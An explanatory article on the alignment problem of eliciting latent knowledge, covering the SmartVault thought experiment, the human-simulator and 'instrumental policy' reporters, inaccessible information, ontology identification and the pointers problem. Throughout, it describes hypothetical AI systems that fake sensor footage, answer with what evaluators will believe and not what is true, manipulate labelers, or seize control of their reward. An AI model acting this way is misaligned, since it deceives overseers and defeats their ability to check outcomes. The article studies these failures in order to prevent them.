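# The human simulator and ontology identification: how failed schemes for training an honest reporter led to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

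## What is a reporter, and what should it tell us?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. A machine-learning model that predicts the world well may use information that does not appear in its predictions. For example, a model that predicts what a security camera will show may have to account for someone tampering with the camera, even though the predicted image is an ordinary picture of a quiet room. Such information is the model's latent knowledge, and the problem is how to train the model to report it.

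Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem at length in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on alignment. Much of the report proposes ways to train a reporter, a component that reads the internal state of a predictive model and answers questions about the situation in natural language. The report follows each proposal with a description of circumstances in which it would fail, and uses the same imaginary building as the setting throughout.

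### The SmartVault

The SmartVault protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room), which can stop even a very sophisticated robbery when used in the right combinations. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know the right combinations, so they build an AI system to find them.

The core of that system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. Many sequences are far too intricate for a person to follow, but a person can still watch the forecast video and judge whether the outcome looks good. The owner collects these judgements and trains another model to imitate them. The system then searches through candidate sequences, uses this model to score the forecast video for each, and executes the sequence with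 the best score. Christiano and colleagues suggest imagining a brute-force search. A practical system would search more cleverly and alternate between acting and looking, but they argue that neither refinement changes how the system basically works.

Some robotics systems already work roughly this way. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) uses visual foresight, in which a video-prediction model predicts the result of each candidate action sequence and a planner scores the sequence by how closely that result resembles a goal.

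The system looks for the action sequence a that maximizes R(P(o, a)), where o is the footage so far, P(o, a) is the forecast video and R is the learned rating. The diamond's location affects this score only through the video, so two plans that lead to the same footage get the same rating, even if one keeps the diamond and the other loses it. Swapping the diamond for a convincing fake scores as well as stopping the thief, and so does making the camera show an old picture. If the real defence carries some risk of an empty pedestal on screen and a trick carries none, the trick scores higher.

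*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, gives a more everyday version in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The people rating the footage see a safe diamond and approve, so training on their ratings pushes the system towards helping thieves who use photographs. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), published earlier the same year as the ARC report, describes a larger-scale case in which a planner covertly gathers resources and uses them to fake what the cameras show. The faked scene can look much better than any achievable future, so a search for good-looking futures would favour it.

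Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to add precautions, such as installing cameras that watch one another, telling the raters to look harder, or sending somebody into the vault to write a report, but they did not want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat all the sensors at once, and in the worst case it would incapacitate the human inspector and write the report itself. A given set of sensors might happen to be enough, but nobody could count on that in advance. Christiano and colleagues also disliked the prospect of people continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system they built to guard it. They did not expect everyone to refrain from building systems that choose plans by their predicted results, even when people can't understand the plans, because if such systems work well, somebody will have a strong incentive to deploy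 them.

### Asking the predictor

ARC's alternative was to get the missing information out of the predictor. Suppose a plan cuts the camera off from the room and the predictor still forecasts the footage correctly. A predictor that didn't account for the cut would keep forecasting whatever was happening in the room, and would be wrong. Something in the predictor's computation must therefore track the tampering, and in this sense the predictor "knows" about it. The inference is weaker when a cruder rule would produce the same forecast. For example, a predictor that always forecast a diamond would be right about a successful swap without tracking the swap. That explanation becomes unlikely only if the predictor is accurate across many plans, including botched swaps that leave the pedestal empty.

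The owner doesn't need the reporter to say much. Suppose the forecast videos for three plans all show a diamond on the pedestal. Under the first plan the diamond is really there, under the second it is a fake, and under the third somebody has rigged the camera. When the raters ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, an honest reporter answers yes for the first plan and no for the other two. The raters can mark a plan down after a "no" without learning how the theft worked. The question is also about an object in the world, rather than what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying", which are much harder to define. In the discussion after ARC announced the report, Cotra clarified that the task includes cases where a robber uses technology that no human could understand even with an explanation, because people can still understand that the diamond is gone.

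Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor working in two stages. It first infers what is happening, then renders the result as video, though real networks may not divide so neatly. The reporter is a second output, or "head", attached to the end of the first stage because that is where the information is. It shares all of the first stage's computation, takes a question as a further input, and produces an answer instead of a video.

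The reporter still needs training. In ordinary supervised training, people supply questions with the answers they want, and a number called the training loss measures how far the model's answers are from theirs. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to reduce the loss. The training loss does not measure generalisation, which is how the model behaves on questions unlike those in training.

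The owner most wants answers about plans that people cannot follow, but people cannot label those plans reliably. They would often write "yes, the diamond is there" when it is not. The first strategy in the ARC report therefore labels only the easy cases. A weak AI operates the actuators, so people can understand everything that happens from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only in ways that are obvious to the people watching. They answer questions about these scenarios, and gradient descent fits the reporter to their answers. The hope is that a reporter that is honest about simple plans will stay honest about complicated ones.

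This hope has some basis, since the predictor needs some understanding of the situation to make predictions, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions. But the labels constrain the reporter only on the questions that have them. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives an example from language models. A model trained to reply that nothing happens when you break a mirror, and that anyone who thinks otherwise is superstitious, may have learned to tell the truth, or it may have learned to give that reply to every question, including one about sticking a fork into an electrical socket. More varied examples remove that particular error but leave others.

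Christiano and colleagues set aside a reporter that fits the data by answering correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expected the usual methods of favouring simple models to exclude it. They worried instead about a reporter that works out what a person would believe on seeing the video and gives that as its answer. To describe this reporter exactly, they needed some picture of how the predictor and the person each arrive at their beliefs.

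### Bayes nets as pictures of world models

They chose to use a Bayes net, a graph in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow marks a dependence. Each node has a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Together, the tables determine the probability of every complete assignment of values to the variables. It is easy to generate examples from a net by starting at the top and drawing a value for each node in turn. But reasoning back from an observation to its causes can take a lot of computation, because it means finding the best explanation among many.

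A small net with invented numbers shows how a model can contain information that its prediction leaves out. The net's four nodes stand for the action sequence, tampering with the camera, the diamond being in the room, and the video showing a diamond. Arrows run from the actions to the tampering and the diamond, and from those two to the video. Suppose that, for one action sequence, the tables give a 95 per cent chance of tampering and, independently, a 2 per cent chance that the diamond stays. The video shows a diamond if the diamond is there or the camera has been tampered with, so the probability that it doesn't show one is 0.05 × 0.98, or 0.049. The net therefore predicts a diamond on screen with about 95 per cent probability, while its node for the diamond itself gives a probability of only 2 per cent.

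Suppose a person has a net of the same shape but with different probability tables. The person cannot tell what the action sequence does, puts tampering at 1 per cent, and thinks it 90 per cent likely that the diamond stays. By the same arithmetic, the person expects to see a diamond on screen with probability 1 − (0.99 × 0.10), or 0.901. When the diamond does appear, the person's belief that it is there rises to 0.90 / 0.901, or about 99.9 per cent. The person therefore agrees with the predictor about the video but disagrees almost completely about what happened in the room.

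ARC's nets work in the same way but have far more nodes, ranging from high-level ones, such as whether the diamond is in the room, to low-level ones, such as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the actions, infers a joint distribution over the rest, and outputs the part that concerns the later footage. The person who labels the training data uses a different net. They see the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage, infer the other nodes, and read the answer off the nodes the question is about. To make a claim about what the reporter might learn, ARC had to specify how both the predictor and the person make their inferences, because the reporter draws on the predictor's inferences and is fitted to the person's answers.

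Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that no neural network reasons by tidy inference on one large Bayes net. They expected real models to use heuristics, loose correlations, deduction, internal learning and other methods that nobody has thought of. They still considered a predictor that uses a Bayes net because they were testing whether a training strategy works whatever form the predictor's reasoning takes. A single possible form that defeats the strategy refutes that claim, however unlikely the form may be. A predictor that uses a Bayes net is logically consistent and physically possible, so the strategy must also work for it.

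ARC also replied that powerful models will probably do something like Bayesian inference some of the time, and that it would be odd for a method to work on a messy mind but fail on an orderly one. *My research methodology* adds that a larger and messier model is more likely to have some part with any given convenient property, such as a neuron whose behaviour is easy to understand, but less likely to have that property in every part. ARC conceded that messiness might delay the failure. A method that failed on a pure Bayes net with a billion parameters might work on a realistic model until it reached a trillion, because most of the realistic model's parameters would be doing something else. This concession matters more for practice than for the argument, because a counterexample in a Bayes net shows that a strategy can fail, but not how soon it would fail in a real network.

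### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between two roles, which one researcher can play alone. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might go wrong, including how the predictor reasons there. The builder then says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may reply that the scenario is incoherent once somebody fills in the details, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If that reply holds, the breaker needs another scenario; otherwise, the builder needs another strategy. To win, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. A model meets these conditions if it predicts that the screen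 will show a diamond because a fake will replace the real one, can use words like "diamond" and "room" as people do, and still answers that the diamond is in the room. Replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years would be a poor case for the breaker, since people might disagree about the right answer.

Christiano deliberately sets a low bar for counterexamples. Rohin Shah, commenting on *My research methodology*, asked how he decides that a failure story is compelling enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows that it is not.

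*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* observes that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often conflate them. ARC had at least two. It feared that a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after they gain that ability, perhaps with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Assuming the worst was also convenient, because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to establish how it behaves in practice, and a researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. Christiano compared this approach with theoretical computer science, where people routinely look for the input on which an algorithm does worst, and with early cryptography, when researchers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret before they had formal definitions of security.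 He admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because a theorist can write down a problematic graph in full but nobody can specify a whole world.

He put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. That is high for such a demanding standard, and he said the estimate rested largely on intuition. He also wanted experimental work to continue in parallel, and thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming.

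The sharpest complaint about the method is that it teaches researchers to treat each speculative danger as settled. A commenter raised this on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later post that recommends the game. The commenter argued that researchers contort their proposals to avoid these dangers and end up with strange solutions, having given up simple methods that might have worked. The commenter would rather ask under what conditions a danger arises and run experiments to find out. The author replied that the builder can argue about those conditions, and that the game can also deal in probabilities if the builder states the assumptions that make a counterexample unlikely. The reply is right about the rules, but ARC played the worst-case version, in which a counterexample counts however unlikely it is. A strategy that loses ARC's game may therefore still work on the networks that people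 actually train.

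## What is inaccessible information?

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) described the same difficulty eighteen months before the ARC report. Its main example is a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. People can compare each prediction with her actual words, so they can train the model and measure how good it is. To predict well, the model may build a detailed representation of Alice's thoughts. But its only output is a prediction of her speech, so nobody can ask it what she is thinking. The closest they can get is to ask what she would say in various circumstances. A model that described her thoughts would do almost all the same computation, plus some more to put the result into words.

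### Checking and transfer

Christiano counts information as accessible if people can obtain it in either of two ways. The first is to check it, perhaps with the help of other accessible information. People can check what Alice will do, and they can use randomised experiments to check, at least statistically, what she would do under conditions they can create. They can't check what she is thinking, or what she would do under conditions nobody can create. Some claims are easier to check than others, but Christiano simplifies by asking whether anyone could test the claim even once during training.

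The other way information can be accessible is through transfer. If the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly also answers some further question correctly, that answer counts as accessible too. For example, a model that has learned to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month or year, especially if it works by simulating physics. Christiano thought this kind of transfer "dicey" and did not know whether long-term predictions are accessible.

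Accessible information starts with what people can check directly. A model trained on that information may generalize to report more, and people can use what it reports to check still more. Accessible information is everything that can be reached by repeating these two steps, and all other information is inaccessible. For example, what a bank statement shows is accessible, but how much money the customer has may not be. Similarly, people can find out whether an argument is convincing more easily than whether it is correct.

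A commenter objected that the simplest model might answer the uncheckable questions falsely. Christiano replied that transfer counts only if the answers are right. The weight of Neptune is accessible if the model goes on to report the true weight, but not if it reports 100 kilograms. He also offered a more formal version, in which every question has a code. A new question is accessible if it has some code from which the simplest function that correctly answers every accessible question, given its code, also answers the new one correctly. The commenter was not satisfied, because a person who cannot tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer has no reason to trust either. This is a weakness in the definition, since it allows information to be accessible when nobody can know that it is.

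A later review of the post on the forum LessWrong restates the definition in terms of training: information is accessible when there is "a straightforward way to set up a training protocol" that gets the model to communicate it reliably and accurately. This version is easier to use, though "straightforward" is vague. Under this definition, a new training method could make inaccessible information accessible, and ARC later set out to find one.

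### The instrumental policy

Christiano then asks what happens when people try to train the missing machinery. He calls the original model M, and uses M* for a model that uses M's knowledge to explain what Alice is thinking. Suppose the trainers write a loss function L(x, y), which scores an answer y to a question x. The loss is low if answers are correct where people can check them, and plausible and consistent where people can't. M* does well on this measure, but M does badly because it neither describes Alice's thoughts nor makes up credible stories about them.

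However, the trainers can compute L, so the loss an answer will receive is itself accessible information, and M can predict it. Another model could therefore take the question x and output whichever y will get the lowest loss. Christiano calls this model the instrumental policy and labels it BAD. If somebody asks whether Alice is actually happy, M* translates its internal representation of her psychology into an answer, while BAD gives the answer that will sound most believable to the person asking.

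BAD may also be much simpler than M*. It only has to swap one question for another that M can already answer, whereas M* needs new machinery to translate M's knowledge into words. If M is weak, BAD will perform poorly because M will be bad at predicting what the trainers will accept. But once M can model people and its own training about as well as a human can, BAD should get at least as low a loss as M*, because it can report M's honest estimate whenever that would score best.

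The honest model can even do worse, because the truth sometimes looks wrong. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a later explainer, describes a model that predicts Bob will refuse ice cream. The model's real reason is that Bob refuses it every third day and today is one of those days. A trainer may find it more convincing that Bob refuses ice cream on cold days and today is cold. If the trainers eliminate every mistake of this kind, M* and BAD get the same loss, and the loss gives no reason to expect one over the other.

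Christiano called his argument that training would produce BAD informal, and did not claim it was a proof. Friedl and colleagues (2026) have since proved a related result about feedback that depends only on behaviour, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The human simulator in the ARC report closely resembles BAD, but it gives the answer a person would believe, which may not be the answer with the lowest loss.

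### Why people might need it

Christiano thinks inaccessible information matters because people care about things they can't check. For instance, they want others to be happy and wouldn't settle for seeing them smile on camera. Later in 2020, John Wentworth wrote about a related difficulty, which he called the pointers problem.

Christiano also expects inaccessible information to give a competitive advantage. He imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, which means trying two versions of something and keeping the one that scores better on an easily checked measure. Because the company would use up whatever it couldn't measure, its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, and its research would stop. A competitor that took these things into account would beat it. He fears that people who rely on AI systems only for checkable facts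 would lose in the same way to systems that plan with all the information they have. Such systems could use that information to choose actions without putting it into words.

This becomes dangerous if some of those systems have long-term goals that conflict with human interests. Christiano thinks training could produce such a goal by transfer. A system that learns to maximise its reward over the next fifty minutes might generalise to maximising it over the next fifty years, and acquiring influence would help it do that. In his view, almost any accessible long-term goal is enough to make AI dangerous, whereas AI can help people flourish only if a specific quantity, how well things are really going, is accessible.

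Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in the Alignment Newsletter, was less sure that this is a separate problem. He often thinks about alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time, which assumes that human reasoning still works when extended that far. If AI reasoning extends in the same way, he argued, the main remaining risk is that a system applies its reasoning to the wrong goal, which is the ordinary problem of getting AI to try to do what people want. This is a fair reading, but the difficulty with M* and BAD remains, because BAD can reason well about Alice and still use that reasoning to satisfy the trainer.

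### Ways round the problem

Christiano considered several ways to get M* and was not confident in any of them. One is to start with weak models, which may answer straightforwardly before they can work out what the trainer wants. If models change gradually as they improve, perhaps they will stay honest. He considered this brittle, but had more hope for a version in which each model helps check its successor's behaviour. He also considered looking inside the model, since even a crude understanding of its workings might distinguish M* from BAD. He knew of no concrete proposal for doing this, but saw no clear obstacle either.

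Trainers could instead favour models that use less computation. BAD has a short description, but it seems to do unnecessary work, because it first determines what is true and then selects what to output. Christiano objects that a preference for simple models seems important for getting good performance at all, so replacing it with this one could make the system uncompetitive. A commenter doubted that honesty would save much computation, because an honest model also has to select which true statements to make, how precisely and with what caveats, and doing this well requires computing something about what the trainer wants to hear.

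Trainers might also question two models that cannot communicate but have to tell the same story, in the hope that the truth is the easiest story to agree on. Christiano thought this particular scheme was unlikely to work. He also did not want to rely on keeping a model ignorant of its own training, because a capable model may find out, except where the trainers can hide random choices from the model or use an overseer too capable for it to simulate. Models might also never acquire much important inaccessible knowledge, perhaps because people can justify most conclusions step by step. Christiano doubted that this would hold over the long term.

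Christiano also doubted that either iterated amplification or debate, two leading alignment proposals of the time, would be enough on its own as models became more capable. In iterated amplification, people use many copies of a model to answer questions they couldn't answer alone, then train a stronger model on the results. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. He expected that a model would eventually know something that neither process would bring out. He still thought amplification was the best concrete strategy available. He was trying to identify its hardest cases, and said in the comments that he had not become more pessimistic about it.

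Christiano's argument suggests that a method for accessing inaccessible information would let aligned systems compete with unaligned ones. The LessWrong reviewer was more pessimistic, suspecting that safety and performance trade off against each other, so that any such method would either reduce performance or create a new way for things to go wrong.

### A world without Newton

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a neural network that predicts them accurately far into the future. They also want to know why the planets move as they do. Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, because these are surely the most compact way to make the predictions, but nobody can read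 the laws off its millions of weights. People could also train the network to produce a description in words. But since they don't know the laws, they could only reward descriptions for being short and plausible, and would get a model that is good at sounding plausible.

This example is easier than Christiano's own cases, because if the network stated a precise law of gravity, people could calculate orbits from it and compare them with the sky. Christiano said in the original post that scientific hypotheses didn't worry him much, because they are usually very simple. He worried more about knowledge that resembles intuition, such as a sense that some code will be hard to maintain. Such knowledge may have no justification beyond a long record of good predictions.

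A commenter also questioned whether the network would find Newton's laws at all, since ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the stars without them. Two recent experiments support this doubt. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions on new orbits had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then trained it further to predict gravitational force, and used a formula-searching program to find the law its answers implied. They got five different laws from five samples of solar systems, none of them Newton's and all nonsensical.

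Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the earlier experiment's division of space into thousands of separate bins. They trained transformers on continuous coordinates instead and looked for physical quantities in the networks' internal activity. From networks given only the two most recent positions, they could read off the gravitational force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. From networks given the last hundred, they could read off the force less precisely, with an R² of about 0.9, but could recover the parameters of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly. These networks also made better predictions, so the most accurate predictor need not be one that works with forces. Both experiments used small networks and simulated planets, but they weaken Flint's presumption, because a network could honestly report its own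 picture of the orbits without ever mentioning a law of gravity. Liu and colleagues also note that their method works only if the researcher already knows what to look for, which the people in Flint's world do not.

Flint concluded that engineers should rely less on search, the usual machine learning practice of trying many possible models and keeping whichever scores best. Most technology, from toothbrushes to aeroplanes, comes from design, where somebody understands why the thing will work. Christiano replied that search currently does far better than design in AI, and that he saw his job as preparing for the case in which this continues. Another commenter pointed out that even an AI whose learning algorithm people fully understand becomes partly opaque once it has read a book. Flint agreed, and said he wanted design to play a part in building the basic architecture, which would probably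 still use search to learn about the world. Such design might make a system easier to inspect, but the system would still acquire knowledge that nobody put there.

### When there may be no fact to report

Another objection, from a commenter on Christiano's post, is that some inaccessible information may not exist. Information may be inaccessible because it is hard to obtain, or because the question has no unique answer. The commenter argued that if nobody can possibly tell what Alice is thinking, the safest conclusion is that assuming one right answer doesn't fit reality very well. On this view, people should want an AI that works out what is relevant and helpful to say about her, rather than what she is "really" thinking.

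This is plausible for some questions about Alice's thoughts, but much less so for other examples on Christiano's list. Questions such as whether somebody has broken into a computer, or whether a machine part has a crack that is hard to see, can have borderline cases, but most have definite answers. Even where a question has no definite answer, M* and BAD can differ. *ELK Thought Dump*, a later post on truth and meaning, allows that a statement might be "nonsensical" as well as true or false. An honest model could reply that the question about Alice has no clear answer, while BAD would name a thought if the trainer expected one.

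The objection is stronger against questions of value. Christiano said in the comments that, for a system that chooses actions on people's behalf, the only inaccessible information that ultimately matters is how well an action positions them to flourish. People could know every physical consequence of an action and still disagree about that. His argument therefore needs a question whose answer is both important and definite.

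The post didn't develop any of its examples into a test case. If a training scheme produced a model that called Alice happy, a critic would have trouble showing that the answer was wrong, or that the model contained a better one. Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance of finding a solution in one of the gaps in his argument, and suggested writing a proof that no solution exists and then searching it for a flaw. But without a specific model, a specific training scheme and a question with a clear answer, nobody could say exactly where a proposal failed. Christiano and colleagues supplied these in 2021, using a predictor that must account for a tampered camera and the question of whether a diamond is still in the room.

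## Why is it hard to point a machine at something in the world?

Long before ARC posed its problem, researchers were asking how a machine's model of the world relates to the things people care about. Christiano and colleagues name several of these earlier works as closely related to theirs. The oldest, de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), is about an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one after its programmers have defined its goal in terms of the old one.

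Suppose an agent knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the programmers can define the goal in terms of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, the new model may not include atoms, and the agent can no longer work out how good a given state is. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects a model uses to describe the world.

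An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only its own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejected this option because the people who build an agent care about what happens outside it, and an agent that values its inputs may try to manipulate them.

### Translating between two models

De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal from the old model, O₀, to the new one, O₁. The utility function U gives each state of O₀ a number for how good it is. If a function φ maps each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, the agent can evaluate a new state s as U(φ(s)). De Blanc allows φ to be probabilistic, so one new state can correspond to several old ones, and the agent averages their utilities.

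To choose φ, de Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the hidden state changes with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the resulting state. He also defines a second map, from O₀ back to O₁. With a good pair of maps, the agent can translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and corresponding states should produce similar observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

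He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old interior squares. The goal carries over as expected, with a utility of 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere. A goal about an interior square would carry over less well. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second of the four squares, the same map would give the second of the five squares a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, and nothing in either model determines whether the programmers would agree with those values.

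De Blanc described his method as ad hoc. It works only for finite models that share sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large ones. It would also have trouble with the SmartVault, because it matches states by how they behave and what the agent observes. Suppose the old model has one state for "diamond present", while the new model distinguishes a real diamond from a fake that looks the same whatever the agent does. Both new states match the old one, so the method values the fake as highly as the real diamond.

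### Looking for diamonds

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) approached the problem through AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The reward is part of what it observes, so AIXI, like the SmartVault's planner, can do best by faking its own inputs. Penalties for faking inputs might only delay it, because a capable agent could behave well while it looked for a way to seize control of the reward. Soares also cites a real case where an automated search for an oscillating circuit produced one that used the tracks on its board as a radio to pick up oscillations from nearby computers.

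Soares concluded that goals have to refer to the world, and chose one that seems easy to define. It concerns the amount of diamond, meaning the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. But AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and nothing in a program shows which part of it represents atoms. An accurate program would also model the world using quantum mechanics, where atoms are only approximate patterns with awkward borderline cases. Soares called the task of finding the goal's concepts inside such a model ontology identification. He considered de Blanc's work preliminary and the problem open.

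Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the example on Arbital, a reference site with many pages about alignment. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) chose diamond because it has a crisp physical definition, which avoids some of the difficulty of specifying values. In his page on *ontology identification*, he considers restricting AIXI to worlds made of classical atoms, so that programmers know how every hypothesis represents carbon and can count the diamonds. If the real world is quantum, the simplest classical explanation of the agent's observations is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world that contains the computer, and would not care about real ones. A person would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, but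 Yudkowsky knew of no formula that would make an agent do the same.

He expected the problem to arise well before any AI discovered new physics. A practical system would represent an aeroplane as wings for some purposes and as atoms for others, and would keep finding more efficient ways to represent things. Any such change could mean that a goal no longer referred to the thing it was meant to, even if the system's model of physics stayed the same.

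Translation can also force a choice about values. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people can dispute even if they agree on every fact about its brain. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that "ontology identification" covers many problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods. The differences between de Blanc's corridor and the chimpanzee example suggest that this is right.

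An agent that is unsure could ask its programmers, but then it has to find the programmers in its new model. Yudkowsky also considers limiting the agent to causal models, such as Bayes nets that extend over time, so that people can define a diamond as the cause of pictures of diamonds. But a picture has many causes, and people need a way to specify which one they mean.

### The person behind the label

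Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* illustrates this difficulty with the example of an AI that has to put a strawberry on a pedestal. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person places various objects on the pedestal in front of a webcam, and a second person, User2, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Each press ends a causal chain: a farm grows the strawberry, the first person puts it on the pedestal, and User2 sees it, judges it to be a strawberry and presses the button. People want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but the training labels record only whether User2 pressed the button.

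Suppose that User2 labels 1,000 objects by pressing a button for each strawberry, and gets 990 right. Her ten mistakes are pressing it for nine plastic strawberries and, when she slips on a banana peel, for a scarf. A model that predicts a press only for real strawberries matches 990 of her labels. A model that predicts a press for whatever she takes to be a strawberry matches 999, since it includes her mistakes about plastic. A model of everything that can cause a press, including accidents, matches all 1,000.

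Models of the later steps predict the labels better because they already account for the earlier ones. Predicting User2's behaviour requires considering whether a strawberry is there, whereas a description of strawberries includes nothing about her eyesight or footing. Yudkowsky concludes that, for a sufficiently intelligent AI, the best predictor of the labels always includes a model of the person who gives them. An AI that adopted this predictor as its goal might make a convincing plastic strawberry or build a small robot to press the button. Adding a third person with an override button would not solve the problem, because the AI could model and manipulate that person too.

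The AI can't safely resolve the ambiguity by experiment. If it presses the button itself to test whether presses count, it gets a positive label and concludes that they do. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that it describe the possible meanings to people and ask which one they intended. The problem may also appear late, because a system that understands fruit but not psychology may learn the intended concept and pass every test, then find the better predictor once it understands User2.

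This argument depends on training finding the most accurate predictor. Real training may also favour simplicity, and a model of User2's mind would add a lot of complexity to improve predictions on only ten labels in a thousand. Yudkowsky thought that machine-learning methods might be able to exploit this. For example, an algorithm might keep everything it infers about User2 in a separate part of the model, or stop the strawberry concept from growing more complex once it works well enough. He worried that, despite such limits, the concept would become elaborate enough to contain, in effect, a description of what fools User2. Another Arbital page, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, sets a small version of the challenge, which is to build an algorithm that pursues the real object even though it could fake its own sensory data.

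### The pointers problem

The strawberry example assumes that people's concept refers to something definite. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asked what such concepts refer to. In his opening example, an AI shows somebody pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The person can't inspect the whole world and sees no sign of the genocide in the pictures, so they rank this world level with a similar one without the genocide. They rank other worlds low because they notice news pictures of mass graves. The AI may conclude that people mainly want genocides kept out of the news.

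The AI in this example learns the person's estimate of how good a world is, but the person wants the world to actually be good. Wentworth represents the person as an agent with a causal Bayes net and a utility function u(X), where X is the set of variables in the net. Most of these variables are latent, meaning that the person infers them rather than observing them. Examples are trees, cars and other people's happiness. The person chooses actions that maximise the expected value of u, but may never learn its true value. In a later review of his post, Wentworth imagines paying somebody to etch his name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. He would care whether his name was on the plaque, even though he might never find out.

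Having the AI maximise u itself may not work, because u takes its inputs from the person's model, and some of them may correspond to nothing in the world. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy. An AI that uses that person's model will make poor predictions, but a better model may contain no ghosts whose happiness the AI can put into u. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do. The problem includes defining "correspond".

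Asking people different questions doesn't avoid this. They could rank the AI's proposed actions instead of pictures, but they would have to foresee the consequences, and they might lack the concepts to understand them. A premodern thinker, for example, may have no concept of genetic engineering. The AI could also try to infer values from behaviour, but choosing between two actions only requires people to compare what the actions change. Their behaviour therefore gives no evidence of how much they care about things their choices never affect, such as the happiness of some strangers.

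Wentworth did not think that all concepts are like ghosts. He expected that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise trees, because they are a repeating pattern and examining one helps to predict others. He later developed this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post thought the question was important but not very new, since de Blanc had asked much the same about a single agent that changes its model. The reviewer also objected that people learn, so they have no fixed model and their values must already apply to many possible worlds. The reviewer proposed a utility function that refers to a loose outline of the world, and an agent that considers only hypotheses that fill in this outline. Each hypothesis comes with a map back to the outline, so the agent never has to search for a translation later. This avoids the crisis only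 if the outline can accommodate whatever the agent discovers.

### Depression and other doubtful variables

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) distinguished several difficulties that readers had been conflating. People lack the processing power to evaluate their own values properly. They also can't write those values down in full, so they need a compact way to direct an AI towards them. Many different sets of values fit the same behaviour, and Stuart Armstrong had argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't even rule out the opposite values. An AI might also find it easier to change what people want than to give it to them. Demski thought Wentworth was mainly concerned with another difficulty, that an AI with a perfect description of human values might still not use the concepts in which people express them.

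His example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI models each of these phenomena in detail but has no variable for depression. It shouldn't settle for convincing people that depression is cured, and it would perform badly if it went back to the cruder human model. Wentworth looks for the best translation between the two models. Demski replied that there may be no good translation, in which case he would want the AI to fail gracefully.

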